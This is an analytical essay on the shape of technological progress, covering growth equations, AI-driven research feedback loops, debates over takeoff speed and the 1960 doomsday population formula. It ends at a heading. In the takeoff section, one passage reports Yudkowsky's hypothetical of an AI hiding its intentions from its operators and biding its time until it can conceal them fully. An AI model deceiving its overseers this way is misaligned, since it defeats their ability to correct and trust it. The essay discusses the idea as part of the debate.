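# Is technological progress linear, exponential or abrupt? The models and the evidence

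## The curves and the claims they stand for

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. Few people doubt that the last few centuries have brought a great deal of it. The disagreement is about whether it comes in steady amounts or speeds up, and whether it can arrive or disappear suddenly. This matters for thinking about the long-term future, because extending the same past along different curves leads to very different worlds within a lifetime.

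The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave the dispute its best-known terms in *The Singularity Is Near*. People with an "intuitive linear" view assume that the pace of change they have recently experienced will continue. On the "historical exponential" view, which Kurzweil defends, the pace keeps rising. He defines linear growth as repeatedly adding a constant and exponential growth as repeatedly multiplying by a constant. His example is the human genome. In 1990 sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they expected the whole genome to take a century or longer. The job would take 10,000 years at a fixed pace, but fourteen if the yearly amount doubled every year.

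Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every ten years gives a total closer to 15,000, but the order of magnitude is right. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he complained that people agree that change is accelerating but still expect the next fifty years to bring only fifty years of progress at today's rate.

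One objection is that progress has sometimes gone backwards, as when people in the post-Roman West lost techniques that their ancestors had used. *Exponential technological progress in the 21 century*, an essay that Kurzweil (2020) reissued, argues that even an asteroid strike adds chaos only for a time and eventually deepens the order that evolution creates. This is a partial answer, since it covers setbacks that end in recovery. But it sets no limit on how deep or long a setback may be, so it's hard to say what historical loss would count against it.

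### What people mean by "singularity"

People who expect the most dramatic acceleration often call themselves singularitarians, but the word "singularity" has caused much confusion. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, several of them barely related. Most of the argument goes back to three writers.

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and concluded that once minds greater than ours drive events, "our models must be discarded". Vinge regarded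 superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. For Kurzweil, the Singularity is a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to treating these three ideas as one. He thought they support each other in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. If technology follows smooth curves that let us date future inventions, then the future after superhuman AI is not unknowable, which contradicts the strong version of Vinge's thesis. And if machines that improve themselves work at the speed of transistors, then progress will outrun any curve fitted to the work of human engineers. So someone who extends today's trend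 in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has rejected both of the other positions, perhaps without realizing it.

Mathematicians use "singularity" more precisely, for a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. A pure exponential has no such point, because it is finite at every date. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this objection in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. It is a fair objection to the word, but Kurzweil had already conceded the substance, writing that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that the break would appear only to people with our present limitations. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, likewise denied that anything need become infinite. Economists such as Aghion, Jones and Jones still cite Good, Vinge and Kurzweil together for a singularity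 in finite time, which misreads at least Kurzweil.

An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where Kurzweil writes that an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented on Felten's post, pointed out that an exponential looks the same from every point on it, because shifting it in time only multiplies it by a constant. The apparent bend in a printed graph moves when the vertical scale changes. Anyone looking for a special moment on an exponential path therefore has to define it by something other than the curve, such as machines overtaking people at some task.

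### Four curves

Three of the shapes in the dispute come out of one equation, which Sandberg discusses as a model of how knowledge grows:

dx/dt = g·x^φ

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is its gain per unit of time, and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the present level affects further growth.

When φ = 0, there is no feedback and progress is linear. The gain is the same amount, g, in every period, so x = x₀ + gt, where x₀ is the starting level. The percentage growth rate falls because a fixed gain is a shrinking share of a rising total.

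When φ = 1, the gain is proportional to the level, so progress is exponential: x = x₀·e^(gt). The percentage growth rate and the doubling time (about 0.69/g) stay constant.

When φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached, and progress is hyperbolic. For φ = 2, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − g·x₀·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(g·x₀), where x becomes infinite, so this curve does contain a singularity.

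The S-curve, also called logistic or sigmoid, needs a second constant, K, for the ceiling:

dx/dt = r·x·(K − x)

While x is far below K, the bracket hardly changes and growth is close to exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, and then it slows. Sandberg gives a physical reason to expect a ceiling, or at least a slowdown, for anything made of matter. Even a civilisation that spread at the speed of light would control a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outgrows. He thinks the case for a limit on knowledge is less clear, though the universe may hold only a finite number of useful facts.

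Suppose that a quantity stands at 100 and is growing by 5 a year. All four curves fit that description.

| Curve | Equation | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = 5 | 125 | 150 | 195 | 200 |
| Exponential | dx/dt = 0.05x | 128 | 165 | 259 | 272 |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = 0.0005x² | 133 | 200 | 2,000 | infinite |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | dx/dt ≈ 0.0000556x(1,000 − x) | 128 | 162 | 242 | 252 |

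A short record gives very little evidence of which curve progress is following. After five years, all the curves lie between 125 and 133, a spread that ordinary measurement error could hide. The exponential and the S-curve are still within 2% of each other in year 10, but by year 100 the exponential is near 15,000 and the S-curve is flattening out below 1,000.

The hyperbola goes from 100 to 200 in ten years, to 400 in five more, and to 800 in another two and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings fits into twenty years. Critics sometimes attribute this behaviour to exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess extends Kurzweil's acceleration forward about 27 years, arrives at a doubling every eight hours or so, and attributes the absurd result to the nature of exponential trends.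 His figures instead fit a hyperbola whose doubling time starts at about fourteen years and halves with each doubling.

Kurzweil is partly to blame for this confusion. He writes that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years, and the same again only seven. A reader who keeps halving the time will conclude that progress becomes infinite after 28 years. But his stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives about 12.5 years for the first block, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. These blocks keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite by any date.

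A double exponential falls between the exponential and the hyperbola. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but x stays finite at every date because the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x. Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, first published in 2001, claims this "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" for such things as computer chips. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

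Good's argument doesn't settle which of these would happen, because "better machines design better machines" establishes that there is feedback but not its strength, which φ measures. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Aghion and colleagues expressed Good's idea in roughly this form, with machine capability as x. If each increment of capability is harder to achieve than the last, growth decays towards zero, even though machines keep improving machines. If returns are increasing, capability diverges in finite time.

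Sandberg describes growth theorists who reject any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or started from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out values of φ above 1 and the second rules out values below 1, so only the exponential survives. Sandberg isn't persuaded, and he seems right, because the argument assumes that one equation holds for all time, which nobody should expect of so crude a model. A hyperbola might describe centuries of growth well and then stop applying as its singular date came near. In that case, the date would be a sign that some change of regime had to come first. Felten could think of virtually nothing in nature or society that grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano answered that the growth rate of the human population had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%.

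None of the four curves ever turns down. Modelling regress, meaning the loss of a technique or of the ability to practise it at its former scale or quality, requires adding a term that represents what people forget or can no longer afford.

### Jumps, slopes and stacked S-curves

"Abrupt" progress can mean a level jump or a slope change. The linear quantity stands at 150 in year 10 and has been gaining 5 a year. With a level jump, it would leap overnight to 200 and then go on gaining 5 a year. With a slope change, it would gain 15 a year from year 10 onwards, without a leap. The jump is more striking at the time, but the two paths meet after five years, and the slope change stays ahead from then on. An invention can bring both.

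A convenient measure of a jump's size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. The jump from 150 to 200 is worth ten years on a linear trend of 5 a year. If the exponential quantity, at 165 in year 10, also jumps by 50, that jump is worth a little over five years at the earlier growth rate of 5% a year. The size of a jump therefore depends on the trend that an analyst fits to the years before it, and anyone who fits a straight line to exponential data will find jumps that aren't there.

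Trammell and Korinek describe the Industrial Revolution as a slope change, with global growth rising from near zero to something over 2% a year. The forecasts about AI are harder to place. Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still argue over, with a hard takeoff, which has no obvious precursors and lasts perhaps less than 100 hours. A hard takeoff would look like a level jump in any yearly series, though measurements taken every minute might show a smooth, very steep curve. Similarly, the hyperbola in the table has no break before year 20, but an observer who checked only in years 10 and 19 would see 200 turn into 2,000.

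S-curves can add up to a curve that looks quite unlike an S, and Kurzweil relies on this. In his account, each technical approach starts slowly, grows explosively and levels off, and by then a successor is already at work in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could get no smaller and still hold a vacuum, by which time transistors had a strong market in portable radios. He says the overall exponential consists of a "cascade of S curves".

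Successive S-curves can add up to exponential progress if they are evenly spaced and each ceiling is a fixed multiple of the last. If a new technology takes over every twenty years and the ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, the total grows by an average of about 12% a year, and on a logarithmic scale it forms a staircase that follows a straight line. If the ceilings are 100, 200 and 300 instead, progress is linear. If the ceilings still rise tenfold but the waiting time halves at each step, growth is hyperbolic. The shape of the total therefore depends on how far apart the S-curves are and how much higher each one reaches. Progress can be exponential even though every technology saturates, but the arrival of successors in the past doesn't show that the next will come on schedule.

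### The unit decides between linear and exponential

Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, so the same history can be linear in one unit and exponential in another. For example, when a sound gains 10 decibels every minute, its level in decibels rises linearly while its intensity grows exponentially, multiplying by ten each minute.

In guessing how the Singularity might fail to happen, Vinge suggested that the maximum effectiveness of software may rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, the figure Felten uses for Moore's law (the rule of thumb about the growth of computing power), that maximum rises by a fixed amount every eighteen months. The same machines would then show exponential progress when measured in operations per second and linear progress when measured by what their programs can do.

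Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, describes how linear progress can look exponential. Machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + bt, from far below the human level. People are poor at noticing differences among systems much less capable than themselves, so they perceive something closer to e^(a+bt). They see little change for a long time and are then surprised by a rush past the human range, even though the underlying progress never accelerated.

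So we can't say whether progress is linear or exponential until we choose how to measure it. That is easy for tonnes of steel or numbers of people, which have a natural zero and can meaningfully double. Intelligence and "technological capability" have no such scale, so anyone who says they grow exponentially has chosen one, usually without defending the choice.

Some features of a curve survive a change of unit, though. A fall remains a fall in any unit that ranks outcomes in the same order, so regress is easier to establish than acceleration. The logarithm of the hyperbola in the table also still goes to infinity in year 20.

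### Four things that "progress" can mean

Even with the unit settled, people measure at least four different things, and these can diverge. Kurzweil finds acceleration in measures ranging "from the amount of human knowledge to the size of the economy", and treats them as evidence of a single process.

Knowledge is what at least one person understands or has written down. Best performance is the record set by, for example, the fastest computer, the most efficient engine or the widest dome. Widespread use is the number of people who have a technology. Kurzweil switches to this measure when he says that the World Wide Web reached mass adoption within a decade of its inception, where mass adoption means use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. Economic output is the value of what people produce, and it depends on a great deal besides technology.

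Inferring one of these claims from another takes extra premises. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* lays out the premises Kurzweil needs to draw conclusions about incomes. He must assume that income growth depends mainly on growth in labour productivity, and that labour productivity grows primarily through technical improvement. If either premise is false, chips can double in power every year while wages grow slowly.

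The measures can also diverge. A building technique may survive in a manuscript after the last mason who practised it has died. Use has then dropped to zero, but knowledge, generously defined, has not declined. A small workshop may also keep making glass as fine as ever for one court after ordinary households have gone back to wood and clay. Best performance is then unchanged, though most people who lived through the change would have called it a loss.

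## Theories of why progress would speed up, stay steady or jump

Fitting a curve to past progress doesn't explain why progress took that shape or tell us whether the pattern will continue. Growth economists look for the explanation in how people produce ideas. The shape depends heavily on whether existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier or harder, and by how much.

### The idea production function

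Most of their models contain some version of one equation:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, so dA/dt is how much technology improves in a year. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ = 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much.

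The exponent φ measures the net effect of existing technology on the search for more. Good tools help people find better ones, which raises φ. Heylighen stresses this effect in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*: as techniques improve, people develop, test and communicate ideas with less effort, and have more time and money left for research. But researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the hard ones to their successors and lowers φ.

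If the number of researchers is constant, δL^λ is also constant, and the equation reduces to the one that produces the linear (φ = 0), exponential (φ = 1) and hyperbolic (φ above 1) curves. Values of φ between 0 and 1 make growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that technology grows with the square of time when φ = 0.5.

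The economist Paul Romer's influential 1990 model has φ = 1, so a steady number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. This result depends on φ happening to be exactly 1, since growth would slow indefinitely at φ = 0.99 and reach infinity in finite time at φ = 1.01. The model also implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had multiplied without raising the growth rate, and proposed a φ below 1.

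To see what happens in Jones's version, divide both sides of the equation by A. The percentage growth rate of technology is then

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

More researchers raise the top of this fraction, and better technology raises the bottom. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. The fraction stays constant only when the two match, which gives

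g = λn/(1−φ)

Whatever its starting value, technology's growth rate settles at λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If technology grows faster than this, technology to the power 1−φ grows faster than the number of researchers to the power λ, and growth slows down. If technology grows more slowly, growth speeds up. With λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and 2% more researchers every year, technology ends up growing at 3% a year.

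In Jones's model, progress can be steadily exponential without φ taking one exact value, but only while the research workforce keeps growing. A one-off increase in researchers speeds up growth for a while and permanently raises the level of technology, but it doesn't permanently change the growth rate. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate drifts towards zero, although the absolute gains may keep rising. Romer's and Jones's theories would therefore give very different forecasts for a world whose population has levelled off.

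### More people, more ideas

Jones takes the growth of the workforce as given. For most of history, though, that growth depended on technology, because better techniques could feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer built this dependence into a model in 1993.

Suppose that a fixed share of people come up with new ideas, so that the population, P, can stand in for L. Land is scarce, so each additional person lowers the average income. We can write income per person as A/P^θ, where θ (theta) measures how much crowding lowers it. Now add Malthus's assumption that people have more surviving children whenever income exceeds the subsistence level, which we can set at 1. The population then grows until A/P^θ is back to 1, so

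P = A^(1/θ)

Putting this population into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ·A^(φ + λ/θ)

Growth is hyperbolic if φ + λ/θ is above 1, a condition that is easy to meet. For example, if θ is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. With λ = 0.75, growth is then hyperbolic for any φ above −1.25. Progress would still accelerate even if discoveries made later ones much harder to find, because the number of people looking would grow faster than the difficulty. In the simplest case, where λ and φ are both 1, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, which is roughly the pattern Kremer reported for the distant past.

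People produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output raises the population. The last link in this loop broke as countries grew rich and parents began to have fewer children, so further gains in output raised incomes instead of the population. Workforce growth then no longer depended on technology, as in Jones's model, where growth settles at λn/(1−φ).

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reconciles two facts that seem to conflict. Growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, but output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. On his account, rising output used to increase labour, capital and technology, but then it stopped increasing labour. This seems a better explanation than treating only one of the trends as real. It also means that past acceleration alone is no reason to expect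 more, because something would have to make rising output increase the number of researchers again.

### When AI does the research

AI systems might speed up technological progress. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Davidson's proposal as a new feedback loop in which AI systems take the place of people. More ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. This loop could run faster than the one that depends on people, because a company can copy a program much faster than parents can raise a child.

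*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a two-step feedback loop. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then builds systems that enlarge it further. The idea production function shows how strong this feedback has to be.

Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, their effective number is L = C·A. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation, which gives

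dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Suppose that C is fixed. The growth rate then rises as the software improves if λ + φ is above 1, or equivalently, for φ below 1, if

λ/(1−φ) > 1

Economists call this ratio the returns to research and usually write it as r. It also multiplies n in Jones's formula, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles, over the long run, when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the effective workforce, and so on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the same condition for what Davidson calls a "software-only singularity", in which nobody adds any chips.

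Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months. With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, r is 1.5. The second doubling then takes about 10.1 months and the third 8.5, and the infinite series of doublings takes a little over six years in total. With φ = 0 instead, r is 0.75, and the second and third doublings take 14.3 and 17 months. Progress keeps slowing in this second case, even though AI does all the research in both.

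People still do part of the work today. To account for this, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies r by two factors: how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets 1% more efficient, and how much research effort increases when AI becomes 1% more capable. Progress accelerates without outside help if the product of all three is above 1. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this acceleration. The paper's rough calibration puts the feedback below the threshold but rising. Each point on a capabilities index adds about 9% to research productivity, but 15% would be needed.

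A shortage of computing power could weaken the loop even if r is high, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the extreme case, research effort equals whichever is scarcer, researchers or experiments. Once there are more AI researchers than the chips can keep busy, additional ones contribute nothing. Effort then stays constant, and with φ = 0.5 efficiency again grows with the square of time. In milder cases the feedback fades gradually.

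Better algorithms might loosen this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments of a fixed size, the number they can run rises in proportion to A, and the condition on r doesn't change. If only experiments at the scale of the newest models are informative, and those models keep growing, the shortage will get worse. Cunningham and colleagues consider the question unresolved. They report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Higher revenue from better AI could also pay for more chips, though companies can't build factories and power stations as fast as they can copy software.

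The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but Ord points out that a developer has to finish a new system before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below three months, there are at most four rounds of improvement in a year, and each can add only a finite amount. Progress could still be faster than any exponential, but it could not become infinite. A true singularity would require generation times to shrink quickly towards zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which computers do the research needed to double their own speed. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, their speed becomes infinite after four. Nobody expects training and testing a new model to take no time, so a high r is a reason to expect progress to accelerate, perhaps a great deal,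 but not to become infinite.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a stronger claim than the condition on r. The claim is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A burst of fast growth that soon levels off would not qualify. Thorstad cites a model of Nick Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and his other four objections are reasons to doubt that anyone has it.

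One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, and argues that using AI as the fisherman won't help, because the scarcity lies in the pond. That seems right, but the model already accounts for this scarcity, since a φ below 1 means that each further 1% of progress takes more work than the last. In the example with φ = 0.5, the doublings still came faster and faster. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's stronger point is about how far the process has to go. To predict growth over many orders of magnitude, we have to assume that φ and λ hardly change, and even a slow decline in r would eventually take it below 1.

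His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI can speed up nine tenths of the work in a process without limit, and the rest not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues, who are on the other side of the debate, reach a similar result. In their model, when AI improves only some of the algorithms used to train a system, there is a "growth spurt" in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because the other algorithms limit it.

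Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips need energy, materials and expensive factories. Growth must therefore slow eventually, but we can't tell from these limits when it will. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise expect frictions to turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, and say nobody knows at what point this will happen in automated AI research. If the ceiling on AI capability is far above the human level, most of what people worry about could happen before AI reaches it.

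His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction, so exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The feedback loop in the equations also depends on how much research a given set of chips can do, so it doesn't need intelligence to grow exponentially on any scale.

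Thorstad's criticism of earlier defences is more successful. Chalmers (2010) rested his argument on the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. As Thorstad replies, this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

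In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad partly by falling back on a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they argue is much easier to defend than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth with evidence on r, including estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues for past software. One of those estimates has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values on both sides of 1 and so doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

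A reader of their paper questioned whether a thousand copies of an AI system amount to a thousand researchers, because the copies share the same training and blind spots. A co-author replied with a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. A company that hires more engineers has to accept less able ones, while every copy of Ava would be as good as the first, and the copies could learn different things. The reader thought this would work for a few copies, but called a company staffed entirely by Avas a "groupthink factory".

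The disagreement is about one more exponent, γ (gamma). If the effective workforce grows only as (C·A)^γ, the condition for acceleration becomes γ·λ/(1−φ) > 1. With r = 1.5, γ must be above two thirds for progress to accelerate. The paper assumes γ is about 1, which is plausible for routine experiments that teams can run in parallel, but less plausible for research that depends on original ideas.

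*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the philosophers' criticism, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a rapid and dangerous rise in capabilities is still credible. The arguments support roughly this conclusion. Thorstad has shown that nobody has good grounds for assuming acceleration over many orders of magnitude, but a growth spurt of one or two orders needs much weaker assumptions.

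### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

All of these equations produce smooth curves. People who expect a jump in level need a further reason, such as a threshold that a small improvement can cross. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky resumed the debate in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had defended gradual change in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage.

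Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, including perception, memory and a stock of concepts, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. In his sketch, adding some capacity for reflection was enough to turn an animal that could not build a spear-thrower into one that could build a nuclear plant. Natural selection can't have changed many genes in so short a time, so a small change in design must be able to cause a huge change in ability. An AI project with nineteen of the twenty insights it needs might therefore have achieved very little. After finding the last one, it could run the result on a hundred times as many chips, which evolution could never do with a brain.

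He also thinks that small differences in ability can have large consequences. For example, an AI system that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators would have reason to behave well and wait, while one that could hide all of them would no longer have that reason. So behaviour could change suddenly even if abilities rose smoothly.

Self-improvement has a threshold too, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear reactor's. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. If it produces 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than one twenty-thousandth of its original size, and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. The returns to research have the same kind of threshold at r = 1.

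However, at a multiplication factor of 1.001, a nuclear reaction still needs almost 700 generations to double. It looks like an explosion because neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, while generations of AI models have lasted months. A loop of AI self-improvement that has only just crossed the threshold would therefore speed up slowly at first, unless AI systems could improve themselves without waiting for a new round of training.

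### Christiano's case for visible precursors

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would also be extremely valuable, so people would use it, and the world would already be changing fast by the time its successor arrived. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before AI that is great at it. Christiano therefore expects powerful AI to affect the world sooner than Yudkowsky does, so "slow takeoff", the usual name for Christiano's view, is rather misleading.

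This argument relies largely on competition. If a project could raise a large sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier another project could have raised half as much, trained a less powerful system that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A single missing insight could prevent this only if it were very valuable and everyone else had overlooked it. Christiano thinks this is rare in large industries, where many people are looking for such insights and most gains come from many small improvements. AI Impacts, a research group, likewise judges in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that large technological jumps have been uncommon.

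He also answers the argument about chimpanzees. Evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, not for building things, and a trait that isn't selected for can change abruptly once it becomes a by-product of something else. AI developers, in contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. If general reasoning helps a lot, they will accept slower and more expensive systems to get a crude version of it early.

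Yudkowsky replied that this explains away the one relevant case and then treats smooth progress as the default. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argued, it found a small change in design that produced a large gain in generality, so such changes exist. He also asked what kind of AI could double the world economy in four years but not build a better AI. These are reasonable points, but the existence of such a change doesn't show that developers will reach it unprepared. Thousands of them are deliberately searching for generality and selling whatever partial version they find. So Christiano is more convincing about products that many companies compete to improve, and Yudkowsky's case is strongest for abilities that are useless until they are nearly complete.

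### What each side expects to see

Christiano proposed a test of his view, which predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI suddenly ends the world as we know it, partly because regulation and bureaucracy would keep earlier systems from having much effect. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives such a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, so both consider it possible and differ mainly over whether it is the normal course.

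World output is a poor way to settle this in advance, because both men expect it to look ordinary for some time. Output could also stay on trend while AI improved gradually, if regulators kept AI out of hospitals and building sites. That would fit Yudkowsky's forecast but not his reason for it.

Other signs should appear earlier. If Christiano is right, competing developers should stay close together, revenue should grow along with capabilities, and AI should noticeably speed up research well before it can do all the research itself. If Yudkowsky is right, scores should leap after a single new idea, or one project should pull far ahead of better-funded rivals. His theory allows for precursors, but he expects people to recognize most of them only in hindsight, which makes the theory harder to test.

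Even a takeoff that met Christiano's definition could leave little time to react. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do everything people do and AI output triples every year. Suppose people keep producing 100 units a year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
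| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output also grew a little. It doubles again in year 5 alone. This would count as a slow takeoff, even though AI accounted for only about 1% of output at the start of the five years.

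## Population and output over thousands of years

If more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow the population to grow, progress should have sped up as the population rose. Testing this requires a long record, so several researchers have fitted curves to estimates of world population or output that cover all of recorded history and the time before it. The estimates for the earlier period involve a good deal of guesswork.

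### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in *Science*:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The term in brackets is the time left until November 2026, when it reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite population. Since the exponent is almost exactly 1, the curve is very nearly the hyperbola with φ = 2.

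The three engineers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the formula typically differed from them by about 7%. Their explanation was that animals mostly compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people can communicate and cooperate against nature, so larger numbers may help. Their title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, although they put its margin of error at five and a half years.

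About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. The table compares the formula with population figures up to 1990 from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and with United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
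| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the population was higher than the formula predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the formula against the actual population and puts the departure from the formula at around 2000.

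But the break was visible in growth rates much earlier. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, when the formula implied only 1.6%. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9%. In the 1980s the formula implied 2.4%, and actual growth was 1.8%. So the acceleration had ended by the 1970s, but the lead built up before then hid this in the population totals for another twenty years.

The close fit to earlier centuries is also less impressive than it looks. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the equation extremely accurate for the years 1 to 1958, but for the year 1 the equation gives 95 million people, while Kremer's series has 170 million. The 7% error measures the equation's fit to one set of estimates, and other scholars' estimates can differ from that set by far more than 7%.

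Researchers who fit a hyperbola to newer data get a later date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) used both population and economic series and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

### Kremer's million years

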